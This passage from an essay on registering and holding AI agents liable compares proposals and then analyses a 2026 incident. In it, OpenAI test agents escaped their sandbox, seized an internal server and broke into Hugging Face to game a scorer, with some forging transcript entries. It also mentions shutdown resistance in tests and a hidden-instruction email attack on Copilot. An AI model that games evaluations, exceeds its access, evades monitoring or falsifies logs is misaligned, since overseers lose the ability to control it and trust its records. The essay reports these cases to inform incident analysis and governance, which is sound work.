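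The economist James Broughel replied in the same month. He describes their regime as one in which compute providers, payment companies and other firms would be liable for dealing with an unregistered agent that holds no capital. He summarizes the mechanism fairly, but he also writes that they "endorse" it, although they call their essay an exploratory test and not a recommendation. He doesn't discuss Hadfield, whose proposal differs in several ways.

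| | Hadfield | Cowen and Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those acting autonomously in markets | Those that nobody can trace to an accountable party |
| Needed to register | An accountable person or business, unless the law makes agents legal persons | A lasting identity and capital that courts can seize |
| Risk to a careless counterparty | A penalty for not checking | Possibly liability for the agent's conduct |
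| Purpose | A recommendation | A thought experiment |

Broughel mainly objects that the regime can reach only agents that depend on lawful infrastructure. The regime assumes that agents want something the legitimate economy sells and care about building up capital. An agent with its own hardware, stolen credentials and some cryptocurrency could ignore it. Cowen and Pearson concede most of this, writing that the rules would catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with."

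Broughel doesn't think this makes the rules worthless. Banks must verify their customers even though some fake their identities, and he would judge both those rules and a register by whether they improve behaviour at the margin. He also suggests that compute providers and payment processors collect a small fee on each agent transaction. A one-cent fee would add three cents to the travel agent's three bookings and $100,000 to ten million spam transactions.

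The criticism applies less to Hadfield's scheme, which doesn't require agents to care about money. The travel firm cares about money, and it would lose its whole business if its agent lost its registration. But the "invisible" agents in the title of her 2024 article include some that nobody could trace, and a register would probably miss many of those. Supporters should defend the register as a way to make ordinary commercial agents answerable, which it does better than catching dangerous ones.

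### When the authority is wrong

A tool that can cut a business off from every bank and customer is open to abuse. Broughel cites Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended the programme in 2017 after acknowledging that it had hurt legitimate firms. Broughel blames the harm on the choice of targets and the quiet pressure on banks. He thinks cutting businesses off in this way is defensible when it is done openly, through law, and against conduct that nobody defends.

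Hadfield's proposal meets part of this test, because it would revoke registrations for breaking legal rules. But her article doesn't describe any notice, hearing or appeal. Revocation is useful because it is fast, but that speed also makes mistakes more damaging. If an official revoked the travel firm's registration by mistake on a Friday, the firm might have no customers left by the time a court corrected it. Counterparties would make this worse, because they would face a penalty for serving an unregistered agent but none for refusing a registered one, so they would tend to refuse whenever they were unsure. Such a law would need a fast appeal, and probably a rule that only serious danger justifies cutting off an agent before its deployer has had a hearing. The same problem arises for the AI AGENT Act, a pending US bill that would involve the Federal Trade Commission in registration.

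### Private registers and the ".agent" domain

A private register would avoid handing this power to the government. Hadfield accepts that private schemes could manage dealings between their own members, but argues that they can't handle claims by outsiders. If the travel agent copied a photographer's pictures for its hotel listings, the photographer, who never joined the register, might have no right to use it. Private schemes also tend to multiply. CircleID describes two rival systems that use the internet's domain-name system to prove who owns an agent: the Agent Name Service, which became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026, and DNSid, from a company called Known.

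The most ambitious private plan is to create a new internet ending, ".agent", like ".com" or ".org". The Agent Community Foundation, a non-profit, applied to run it on 12 August 2026. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) explains that each name would belong to an identified person or organisation that accepts accountability for the agents using it. Anyone could tell from the name that someone had accepted accountability, but the holder's identity could stay private until there was a real need to reveal it. The guesthouse owner might therefore have to request the holder's identity, which Hadfield's register would already show.

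These commitments would become part of the foundation's contract with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, and ICANN could enforce them. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair and now an adviser to the bid, also wants to require liability insurance for anyone registering an agent. She would trust an insurer with money at stake more than a marketing firm. The Agent Community itself says that a domain name doesn't make an agent safe.

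Nobody can register a ".agent" name yet. Thirteen applicants, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company, were seeking the ending when ICANN published the applications on 7 October 2026, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. Formal objections can be filed until 16 March 2027, according to Guillon's *New gTLDs* (2026). The foundation is asking for priority as a community applicant, which requires at least 12 of 16 points from an independent panel, as Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* explains. Nemethi expects that evaluation in 2027. If the bid falls short, the ending could go to auction, and Dyson says the foundation doesn't have the money to win one.

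Even if the foundation wins, nobody will have to use a ".agent" name or check one. An agent that lost its ".agent" name for cheating guesthouses could move to a ".com" address the same day and keep booking rooms, unless banks or booking sites required ".agent".

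## Registering agents as company-like entities

Hadfield thinks lawmakers can decide what counts as one agent, as they once decided what counts as one company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes the comparison literally by proposing that each agent act through a kind of company. The law would hold that company responsible regardless of how much software was inside it. Other proposals borrow less from company law. Some add bonds and insurance, and others record exactly what an agent has authority to do.

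### Fifty copies and one bad booking

Suppose a business asks the travel firm to book rooms for 50 employees attending a conference in Lisbon. The firm's agent starts 50 copies of itself, one for each traveller. Thirty run on the large AI company's model and 20 on a cheaper model from another developer. Copy 37, which runs on the cheaper model, has to reserve a single room for four nights at €100 a night. The guesthouse's website is slow to confirm, so the copy tries 12 times, and each attempt reserves a room. By the time the one guest arrives, all 50 copies have shut down. The owner has turned other people away from the 11 empty rooms and has lost €4,400.

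| An entry names | Entries involved | What the owner finds | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2 | Two model developers | Neither set the booking rules, and removing a model would stop every other firm that uses it |
| The instance | 51, with the original agent | Copy 37 | It no longer exists and never had any money |
| The deployer | 1 | The travel firm | The firm may have no money, and one entry may cover several different agents |
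| The A-corp | 1 | A company, its assets and its owners | The company may be almost empty |

Registering the deployer is enough here, since the owner mainly needs someone to sue. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a responsible human "thin identity". They don't think it will be enough once agents work for months with little supervision, because the humans won't be able to foresee or check most of the agents' decisions. When a Walmart employee attacks someone, the law can punish the employee as well as Walmart, because the employee is best placed to prevent the attack. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalise agents for the same reason.

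That requires what they call "thick identity", which means sorting software into units that each have a stable, coherent set of goals. They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why this is difficult. Anna takes the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything. The law has to treat them as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

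Nobody knows whether all 50 copies in effect share one goal or whether each pursues only its own traveller's booking. Two copies of the same model can have conflicting instructions, while two different models can work together closely. An agent can also change its model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more often when told that the machine held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is thin, since the models may have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

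### Who owns and runs an A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. The A-corp is an academic proposal, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions partly through software.

The two founders of the travel firm would appear in a public register as the A-corp's owners, and a sale would take effect only once the register recorded it. The founders might put in €20,000 and some prepaid computing time. The main agent would hold a secret digital key, and anything it did with the key would legally be the A-corp's act. It could issue limited permissions to its copies. Copy 37's permission might cover lodging up to €450 in total. The guesthouse's software would check the permission against the register in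 a fraction of a second and refuse the second reservation because it would bring the total to €800.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job. An A-corp couldn't do this, because it would contain no legally separate agent to blame. The founders could lose what they had invested but usually nothing more. Courts could reach their personal assets if they had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues favour this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and they would reconsider it if experience showed that owners faced too little liability.

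Losing money is also supposed to discipline the agents. If the guesthouse wins its €4,400, the A-corp has €15,600 left for computing time and everything else. The main agent then has less money to pursue its goal, whatever that is, so it should give its copies narrower permissions next time. A-corps that manage their copies badly will run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps will behave like coherent agents, without anyone having to work out the goals of the software inside.

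The permissions are the more convincing half of this design, and they can be used without the other half. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software architecture, especially the client-server kind in which one program must request access from another, addresses several worries about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. The founders could set a €450 limit today without creating a new legal entity.

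It is more doubtful that the incentives would work. A travel agent whose task ends with the conference has no obvious use for the A-corp's money next year. The founders do, but a simple register of deployers would also expose them to losses. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent only has to behave as if it has goals, and they have built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. But responding to a penalty in a prompt is very different from managing a bank balance for months. Bankruptcy could remove bad A-corps without any foresight from the agents, but each bankruptcy leaves creditors unpaid, so people like the guesthouse owner would bear much of the cost.

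Another objection is that an A-corp could give money and legal standing to an AI system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can confiscate openly held assets more easily than hidden ones. That is true of registered assets, but registration would not stop the system from hiding others.

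### Werbach's three tiers

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme with three tiers. It focuses less on the agent's motives and more on ensuring there is money to pay a claim.

1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
2. Standard registration records a defined set of attributes and gives the registrant legal protections in return. Werbach treats limited liability as an incentive, with courts able to lift it as a backstop.
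3. Full registration adds a surety bond and a "Ricardian contract" for settling disputes. A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay if the registrant doesn't. A Ricardian contract is an agreement that people can read and software can process.

If a €10,000 bond backed the travel firm's agent, the guesthouse could recover its €4,400 even if the firm had closed. But if the same fault hit 20 guesthouses, their claims would total €88,000 and each would get €500. If the contract set out beforehand who decides a claim and what counts as proof, the guesthouse owner could avoid a lawsuit over a small sum.

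Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls, and manage the bond with a program that runs on it. The proposal by Arbel and colleagues would avoid blockchains because it depends on a government that can identify owners and enforce the rules. For the guesthouse, this choice matters less than whether the bond is large enough.

### Could insurance keep a voluntary register going?

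Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, and the resulting insurance market to keep firms registering without a government mandate. The cycle would probably start with claims. If every claim included the agent's identifier, insurers could learn which agents cause losses and charge careful firms less. Hotels and banks might then prefer insured agents, so more firms would register, and their claims would improve the insurers' data.

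For this to work, the identifiers would have to lead to records of accidents and payouts, since an insurer can't set a premium from a list of names. An agent's past would also have to be a reasonable guide to its future. If the travel firm changes its model in March and adds a payment tool in April, an insurer can learn little from a clean record in February. This brings back the counting problem, because no agent builds up a history if every update creates a new entry, but if the entry stays the same, its history may describe software the firm no longer runs.

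Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Car insurance works because one driver's crash doesn't cause thousands of others, but many agents can fail together because they often share code. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a review that found 341 malicious exploits in a marketplace of add-ons for OpenClaw. These exploits had compromised more than 9,000 installations. An insurer that had covered many of those installations could have faced thousands of claims from one cause.

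Finally, firms have to want the insurance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the risk from agents is largely unpriced in existing policies, while insurers are adding more exclusions. A firm that thinks its ordinary policy already covers its agent has little reason to register for another. Exclusions would give it a reason, if affordable separate cover were available. Agents are also becoming harder to insure, according to the same analysis, because their capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability.

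Even without a mandate, the scheme would need legislation, because a private register can't take away a stranger's right to sue a firm's owners. Arbel and colleagues share Hadfield's doubt that voluntary schemes can protect outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who had no chance to choose an insured one. So they want the law to eventually require A-corps for public-facing agents and, like Hadfield, would make businesses check them. Insurance could plausibly sustain a register among airlines, hotels and banks, which can turn uninsured agents away, but it would give the pedestrian much less protection.

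### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may test something like an A-corp. In July 2025 its governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a framework for testing agents. The resolution did not create a new kind of company, but a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create one called the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC).

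The bill was still a proposal as of 19 November 2026, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reported in mid-2026 that the legislature wouldn't consider it until 2027, and the draft requires a three-fifths vote in both houses. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

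An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily business. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain that each AIC would have a single owner, called its member, who must keep it adequately funded. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell the businesses it dealt with that it was a temporary test which the state didn't endorse. The member wouldn't be liable for the AIC's debts unless they had failed to fund it or had used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law.

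The AIC would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. The travel firm would first need to be a Delaware entity, since individuals can't apply. It would describe the risks, prove it had enough capital, list the rules it wanted waived and explain how it would end the test. It would also swear that it could shut the agent off, that it would promptly report harmful events and that officials could audit its records, which include everything the agent received or produced. A committee with ten voting members would normally decide within 30 days. The programme would end after 30 months.

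This is much closer to a licence than to Werbach's basic tier, because the committee can refuse an applicant and officials can later suspend the AIC. It is also optional, and a firm that did not want the liability shield or the exemptions could presumably run its agent through an ordinary company, as it does now.

The June draft has the committee ask whether the plan protects "counterparties" if the test fails, but it defines a counterparty as an entity and excludes individuals. This would include a guesthouse that was a company but not a tourist, although consumer-protection law would still cover the tourist. Participants would also agree to litigate disputes over an AIC's transactions only in Delaware's Court of Chancery, so a guesthouse owner in Europe might have to pursue €4,400 there. Committee members would have to keep the records they received confidential, so a future counterparty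 might never hear about an AIC's earlier accidents.

The plan's main advocates have a stake in it. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the state's work with industry on AICs. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and she has said that a new type of company could greatly benefit the state's revenues, about a third of which already come from company taxes and fees. Delaware therefore has a reason to make AICs attractive, though a scandal would damage the reputation that brings companies there.

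### Registering an agent's authority

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by contrast, would keep the agent a thing instead of making it a company. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a register would list each agent as a "legal object" and link it to at least one identified legal person. The register would also link the agent to "smart legal instruments", which are contracts or other legal documents that software can check while the agent is working.

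For copy 37, the entry would name the travel firm, and the instrument might authorise one room for one traveller. Software would check each reservation against the instrument before it went through and block a second booking. The instrument could also contain a "legal context clause", which brings in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment. If Portugal changed its cancellation rules overnight, the check should use the new rules in the morning. The firm could end the agent's authority by revoking the instrument.

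AULA addresses a weakness in ordinary digital permissions. A security system can confirm that copy 37 had technical access to the booking site, but it can't establish that the travel firm had validly authorised the copy to make a contract, or who is responsible if the firm hadn't. A record of the agent's legal authority would give a court much better evidence to start from.

It also makes the number of agents less important. The paper's definition of an agent includes both a copy of an agent and a group of agents working together, so the Lisbon job could count as one agent, 51 or 52. If every entry led back to the travel firm and a valid instrument, the guesthouse owner wouldn't need to decide which count was right.

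The difficulty is turning law into rules that software can apply. A duty to act reasonably is harder to check than a limit of one room. *Law at the Speed of AI* separates deterministic clauses from those that need "semantic evaluation", which presumably means that a program has to interpret them and may do so wrongly. The paper also lists participants outside the framework as one of its limits and testing in practice as an open question.

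### Does an agent need to be a legal person?

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* presents an argument by Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone to account. The law has long treated companies, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent can act without a human officeholder. Making it a person would let a court name it as a defendant, but would not provide a representative, assets or a way to make the agent stop.

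Rajagopalan considers three situations: one firm builds and runs the agent, the developer and deployer are different but known, or nobody can identify either. She tests five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, and finds that each fails in the third situation because there is no responsible party to apply it to. Her alternative draws on the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and driverless cars, and combines registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life and a power to suspend it.

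Arbel and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that personhood is insufficient. They aren't proposing personhood alone. In May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents, which Arbel and colleagues criticise in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Each company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. But the bill provides no register of keys and doesn't require owners to identify themselves, so a victim might never find out which company to sue. An A-corp would come with a register of keys, a requirement that owners identify themselves, and credentials that the authorities could revoke.

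*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), from Google DeepMind, supports this reply by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. They could let an A-corp own money and lose it in court without giving it any other rights that people have.

It is harder to show that personhood is necessary. The most useful thing an A-corp adds is a separate pot of money. If the founders owed their landlord €100,000, the guesthouse owner wouldn't have to compete with the landlord for the A-corp's €20,000. A bond or an insurance policy could provide the same protection without making the agent a legal person. An A-corp also wouldn't help in Rajagopalan's third situation, because it must have a human owner and these agents have none. Cowen and Pearson quote her as saying that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". That may prove too strong as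 agents improve, but for a commercial product like the travel agent, a registered deployer with a bond would provide most of the benefits of an A-corp.

### Empty shells

Any scheme that limits liability tempts owners to put as little money as possible behind each agent. Suppose a careless operator gave each of the 50 copies its own A-corp with €100 in it. Copy 37's A-corp would owe the guesthouse €4,400 but could pay only €100. The other 49 A-corps would carry on trading, even though the 50 together had held €5,000, enough to cover the whole loss. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime.

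Arbel and colleagues answer that every new A-corp would cost something to register and fund, and that a business split into thousands of pieces is awkward to run. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to serve its customers. But AT&T expects to keep those customers for decades, and a scammer may need an A-corp only for an afternoon. Arbel and colleagues set no minimum capital, so the cost might be little more than a filing fee. They acknowledge that an owner could take out all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. Courts could make such owners pay personally, but few people would sue a stranger in another country over €4,400.

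Delaware would require proof of adequate capital and a separate application for each new use of an agent. Those requirements are manageable for a few dozen test companies but much less so for millions of agents. Werbach's bond is harder to evade, because the owner can't withdraw money that a third party has promised. But he requires the bond only in the top tier, while the legal protections begin in the middle one. A legislature that adopted his plan would do better to grant limited liability only to firms with a bond or insurance.

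The size of the bond could depend on how much the agents are allowed to spend. Fifty copies with a limit of €450 each would need a bond of €22,500, and a two-person firm would pay a yearly fee for it instead of finding the whole sum. The firm would also have a reason to keep its agents' limits low. But spending limits are a poor measure of some harms. A copy with a €450 limit could still leak the passport details of all 50 travellers.

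## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the case for incident logs

A bond or a register of companies helps a victim only if someone can work out whose agent did the damage. In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI had to do this after a break-in. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to help them cheat on the test. Two pending US bills, the AI AGENT Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, cite the incident.

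Hugging Face and OpenAI both had plenty of records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible for the intrusion, but didn't know which model they ran on. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives most of the dates.

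| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
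| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intruder reached any of its data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face |

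Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Willison's (2026) favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that no longer worked.

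OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, but most of that time passed before anyone there was looking for a link. Once it started investigating the alert of 19 July, it took about a day. The server name in Hugging Face's records was in effect an accidental identifier. A deliberate identifier, like those Chan and colleagues propose, might not have worked better, because a deployer adds it to requests that leave by the normal route. These agents left by a route that OpenAI didn't know was open, using other people's credentials.

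More logging wouldn't have fixed the earlier failures either. By 27 June, staff had already linked the suspicious activity to the hacking test and to a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the messages meant. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

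OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of what agents write as they reason. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and if they can't rule out a false alarm in another 30, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its detection after seeing what these agents did. An alert also did reach staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue.

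### Who held the records

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, then matched them against records from its own platform. It recovered the outside logs while it was fighting off the intrusion, partly by luck. If the agents had not left those logs behind, the company would have had only its own records.

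Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing its logs. It first gave them to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. A two-person travel firm would probably need to hire someone to analyze its logs.

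OpenAI held almost everything else, including the agents' messages, the model's training records and full transcripts of each agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Outsiders could see these only by invitation. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

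METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board and roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Each "agent" was one run of a model on one test task, and only two models appear to have been involved. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The message count depends on how a message is defined. METR began with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files. About 63,000 others were separate messages, and METR estimated that a few thousand more were among the entries it couldn't classify. To check for missing agents, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but gaps within the transcripts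 reduced the share of activity it could see to a little over 90%.

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went or how good the company's own investigation was. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR found OpenAI cooperative, and the company supplied more data each time METR pointed out a gap.

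The extra data mattered because METR at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage in the agents' project, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls during editing. METR had far more access than outsiders normally get, but OpenAI could have refused it.

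### What investigators need to find the cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other fields where investigators look for a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three kinds:

- System factors come from how people built the agent. They include its training data, the learning methods, the standing instructions from its developer (the "system prompt") and the scaffolding.
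- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, make a sound decision or carry the decision out. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent has a humanlike mind.

The travel agent's double hotel booking had all three. The agent's scaffolding let it start a second sub-agent without cancelling the first, the first was slow to reply, and the main agent treated the silence as failure. The firm could prevent the same mistake by fixing any one of these.

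To tell the causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documents on the system and its recent changes, and details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools in the incident report. The developer or deployer would keep the complete logs and the more sensitive documents in case an investigator asked for them. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook those instructions for its user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

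There is much more evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion, and it fits the framework well.

| Kind of cause | Evidence | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had sometimes rewarded the main model for getting round obstacles, and had aimed to make it persistent and good at working with other agents | OpenAI's training records |
| Contextual | No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks; these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board | OpenAI's test results and the messages |
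| Cognitive | Agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts; many recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway | Chains of thought |

Hugging Face, the victim, had none of the records in the right-hand column, so it could have reported the damage in detail but could not have explained why it happened.

The model's name wouldn't have been enough either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffolding and system prompt. The result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but it supports recording an agent's whole configuration.

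Even OpenAI's records fell short of what Ezell and colleagues recommend. They want logs to include timestamps, but the transcripts METR received had none for individual actions, so METR had to estimate the times and check its method against 20 exact ones. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to re-run an incident on the same model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so METR couldn't question it. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct way to test an explanation.

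How long a company keeps its logs would have mattered too. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. They recommend something similar, with longer storage for riskier uses. If OpenAI had kept its test logs for only 30 days, an investigation that began on 19 July would have had no logs from before 19 June and would have missed the agents' first message board, which dates from May. Privacy is a weak reason to delete such logs, because an internal test has no customers. Trade secrets are the bigger obstacle, and OpenAI gave them as its reason for many of the redactions in METR's report.

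### What a log of actions can't show

A list of commands shows what an agent did, but people have to guess why. Hugging Face concluded from its reconstruction that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or attempts for about 30%.

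METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The difference still affects what OpenAI should do, because better protection for the answers would do little to deter agents looking for the scorer's code.

Chains of thought are also imperfect evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so future investigators may have less of this evidence.

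Some of the entries were also false, because the agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command when a different one had run. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer, not people. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR believed it had the authoritative transcripts. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors rely on some other record, but neither report says that they do.

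A tamper-evident log wouldn't solve this problem, because it reveals changes made after an entry is stored, and these entries were false from the start. A better protection is a second record that the agent can't reach. Hugging Face had one in its platform logs, which it could compare with the logs the agents left behind. For the travel firm, the payment company's records could serve as the second record.

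Someone also has to analyse the logs. METR's transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so it used AI agents to analyse them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR saw no evidence that the analysing agents lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed if they had. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that collecting incident data doesn't reduce risk by itself and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

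### Who has to report an incident

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covered only Article 73.

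According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Institute for Law and AI understandably doubts that this definition covers the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody was hurt. Even if a site for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face was able to rebuild the affected machines. The intruders read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and some technical records of searches, so the fundamental-rights case is weak. The best argument is probably harm to property, but stolen credentials and a costly clean-up would have to count as serious harm. DLA Piper notes that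 the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

In its guidelines for general-purpose models, the Commission tries to fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches connected with a model, which describes what happened much better. But guidelines can't change the Act, which largely exempts research and testing on models that haven't reached the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the research model behind most of the attack, though that argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol.

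California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, but most of the reportable categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The Secure AI Development Act, a US federal bill, would set up a voluntary reporting system.

A voluntary system is cheap and might attract reports that a narrow legal definition would miss, but the most useful evidence is also the most awkward for developers to hand over. Ezell and colleagues observe that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought, and that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. Developers may also fear prosecution. Schneier asked why the US wasn't charging OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law, and a record of ignored alerts would be useful to a prosecutor. To ease this fear, the Commission states in its reporting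 template that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI did go public the day after it made the connection, but by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit.

A report on the events of 5 July would have been the most valuable. By then agents had seized control of a server inside OpenAI but hadn't yet broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI told the maker of the server's software about the flaw, but an outside authority might have asked harder questions before the tests resumed. Rules that require reports only after serious harm miss events like this. Ezell and colleagues cite the OECD's term "AI hazards" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and note that aviation collects reports of near misses as well as accidents. METR has similarly called for companies to systematically log cases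 in which agents clearly go against what their developers or users intended, with a deeper investigation of the most serious cases, according to The Decoder.

### Would a register have reached an internal test?

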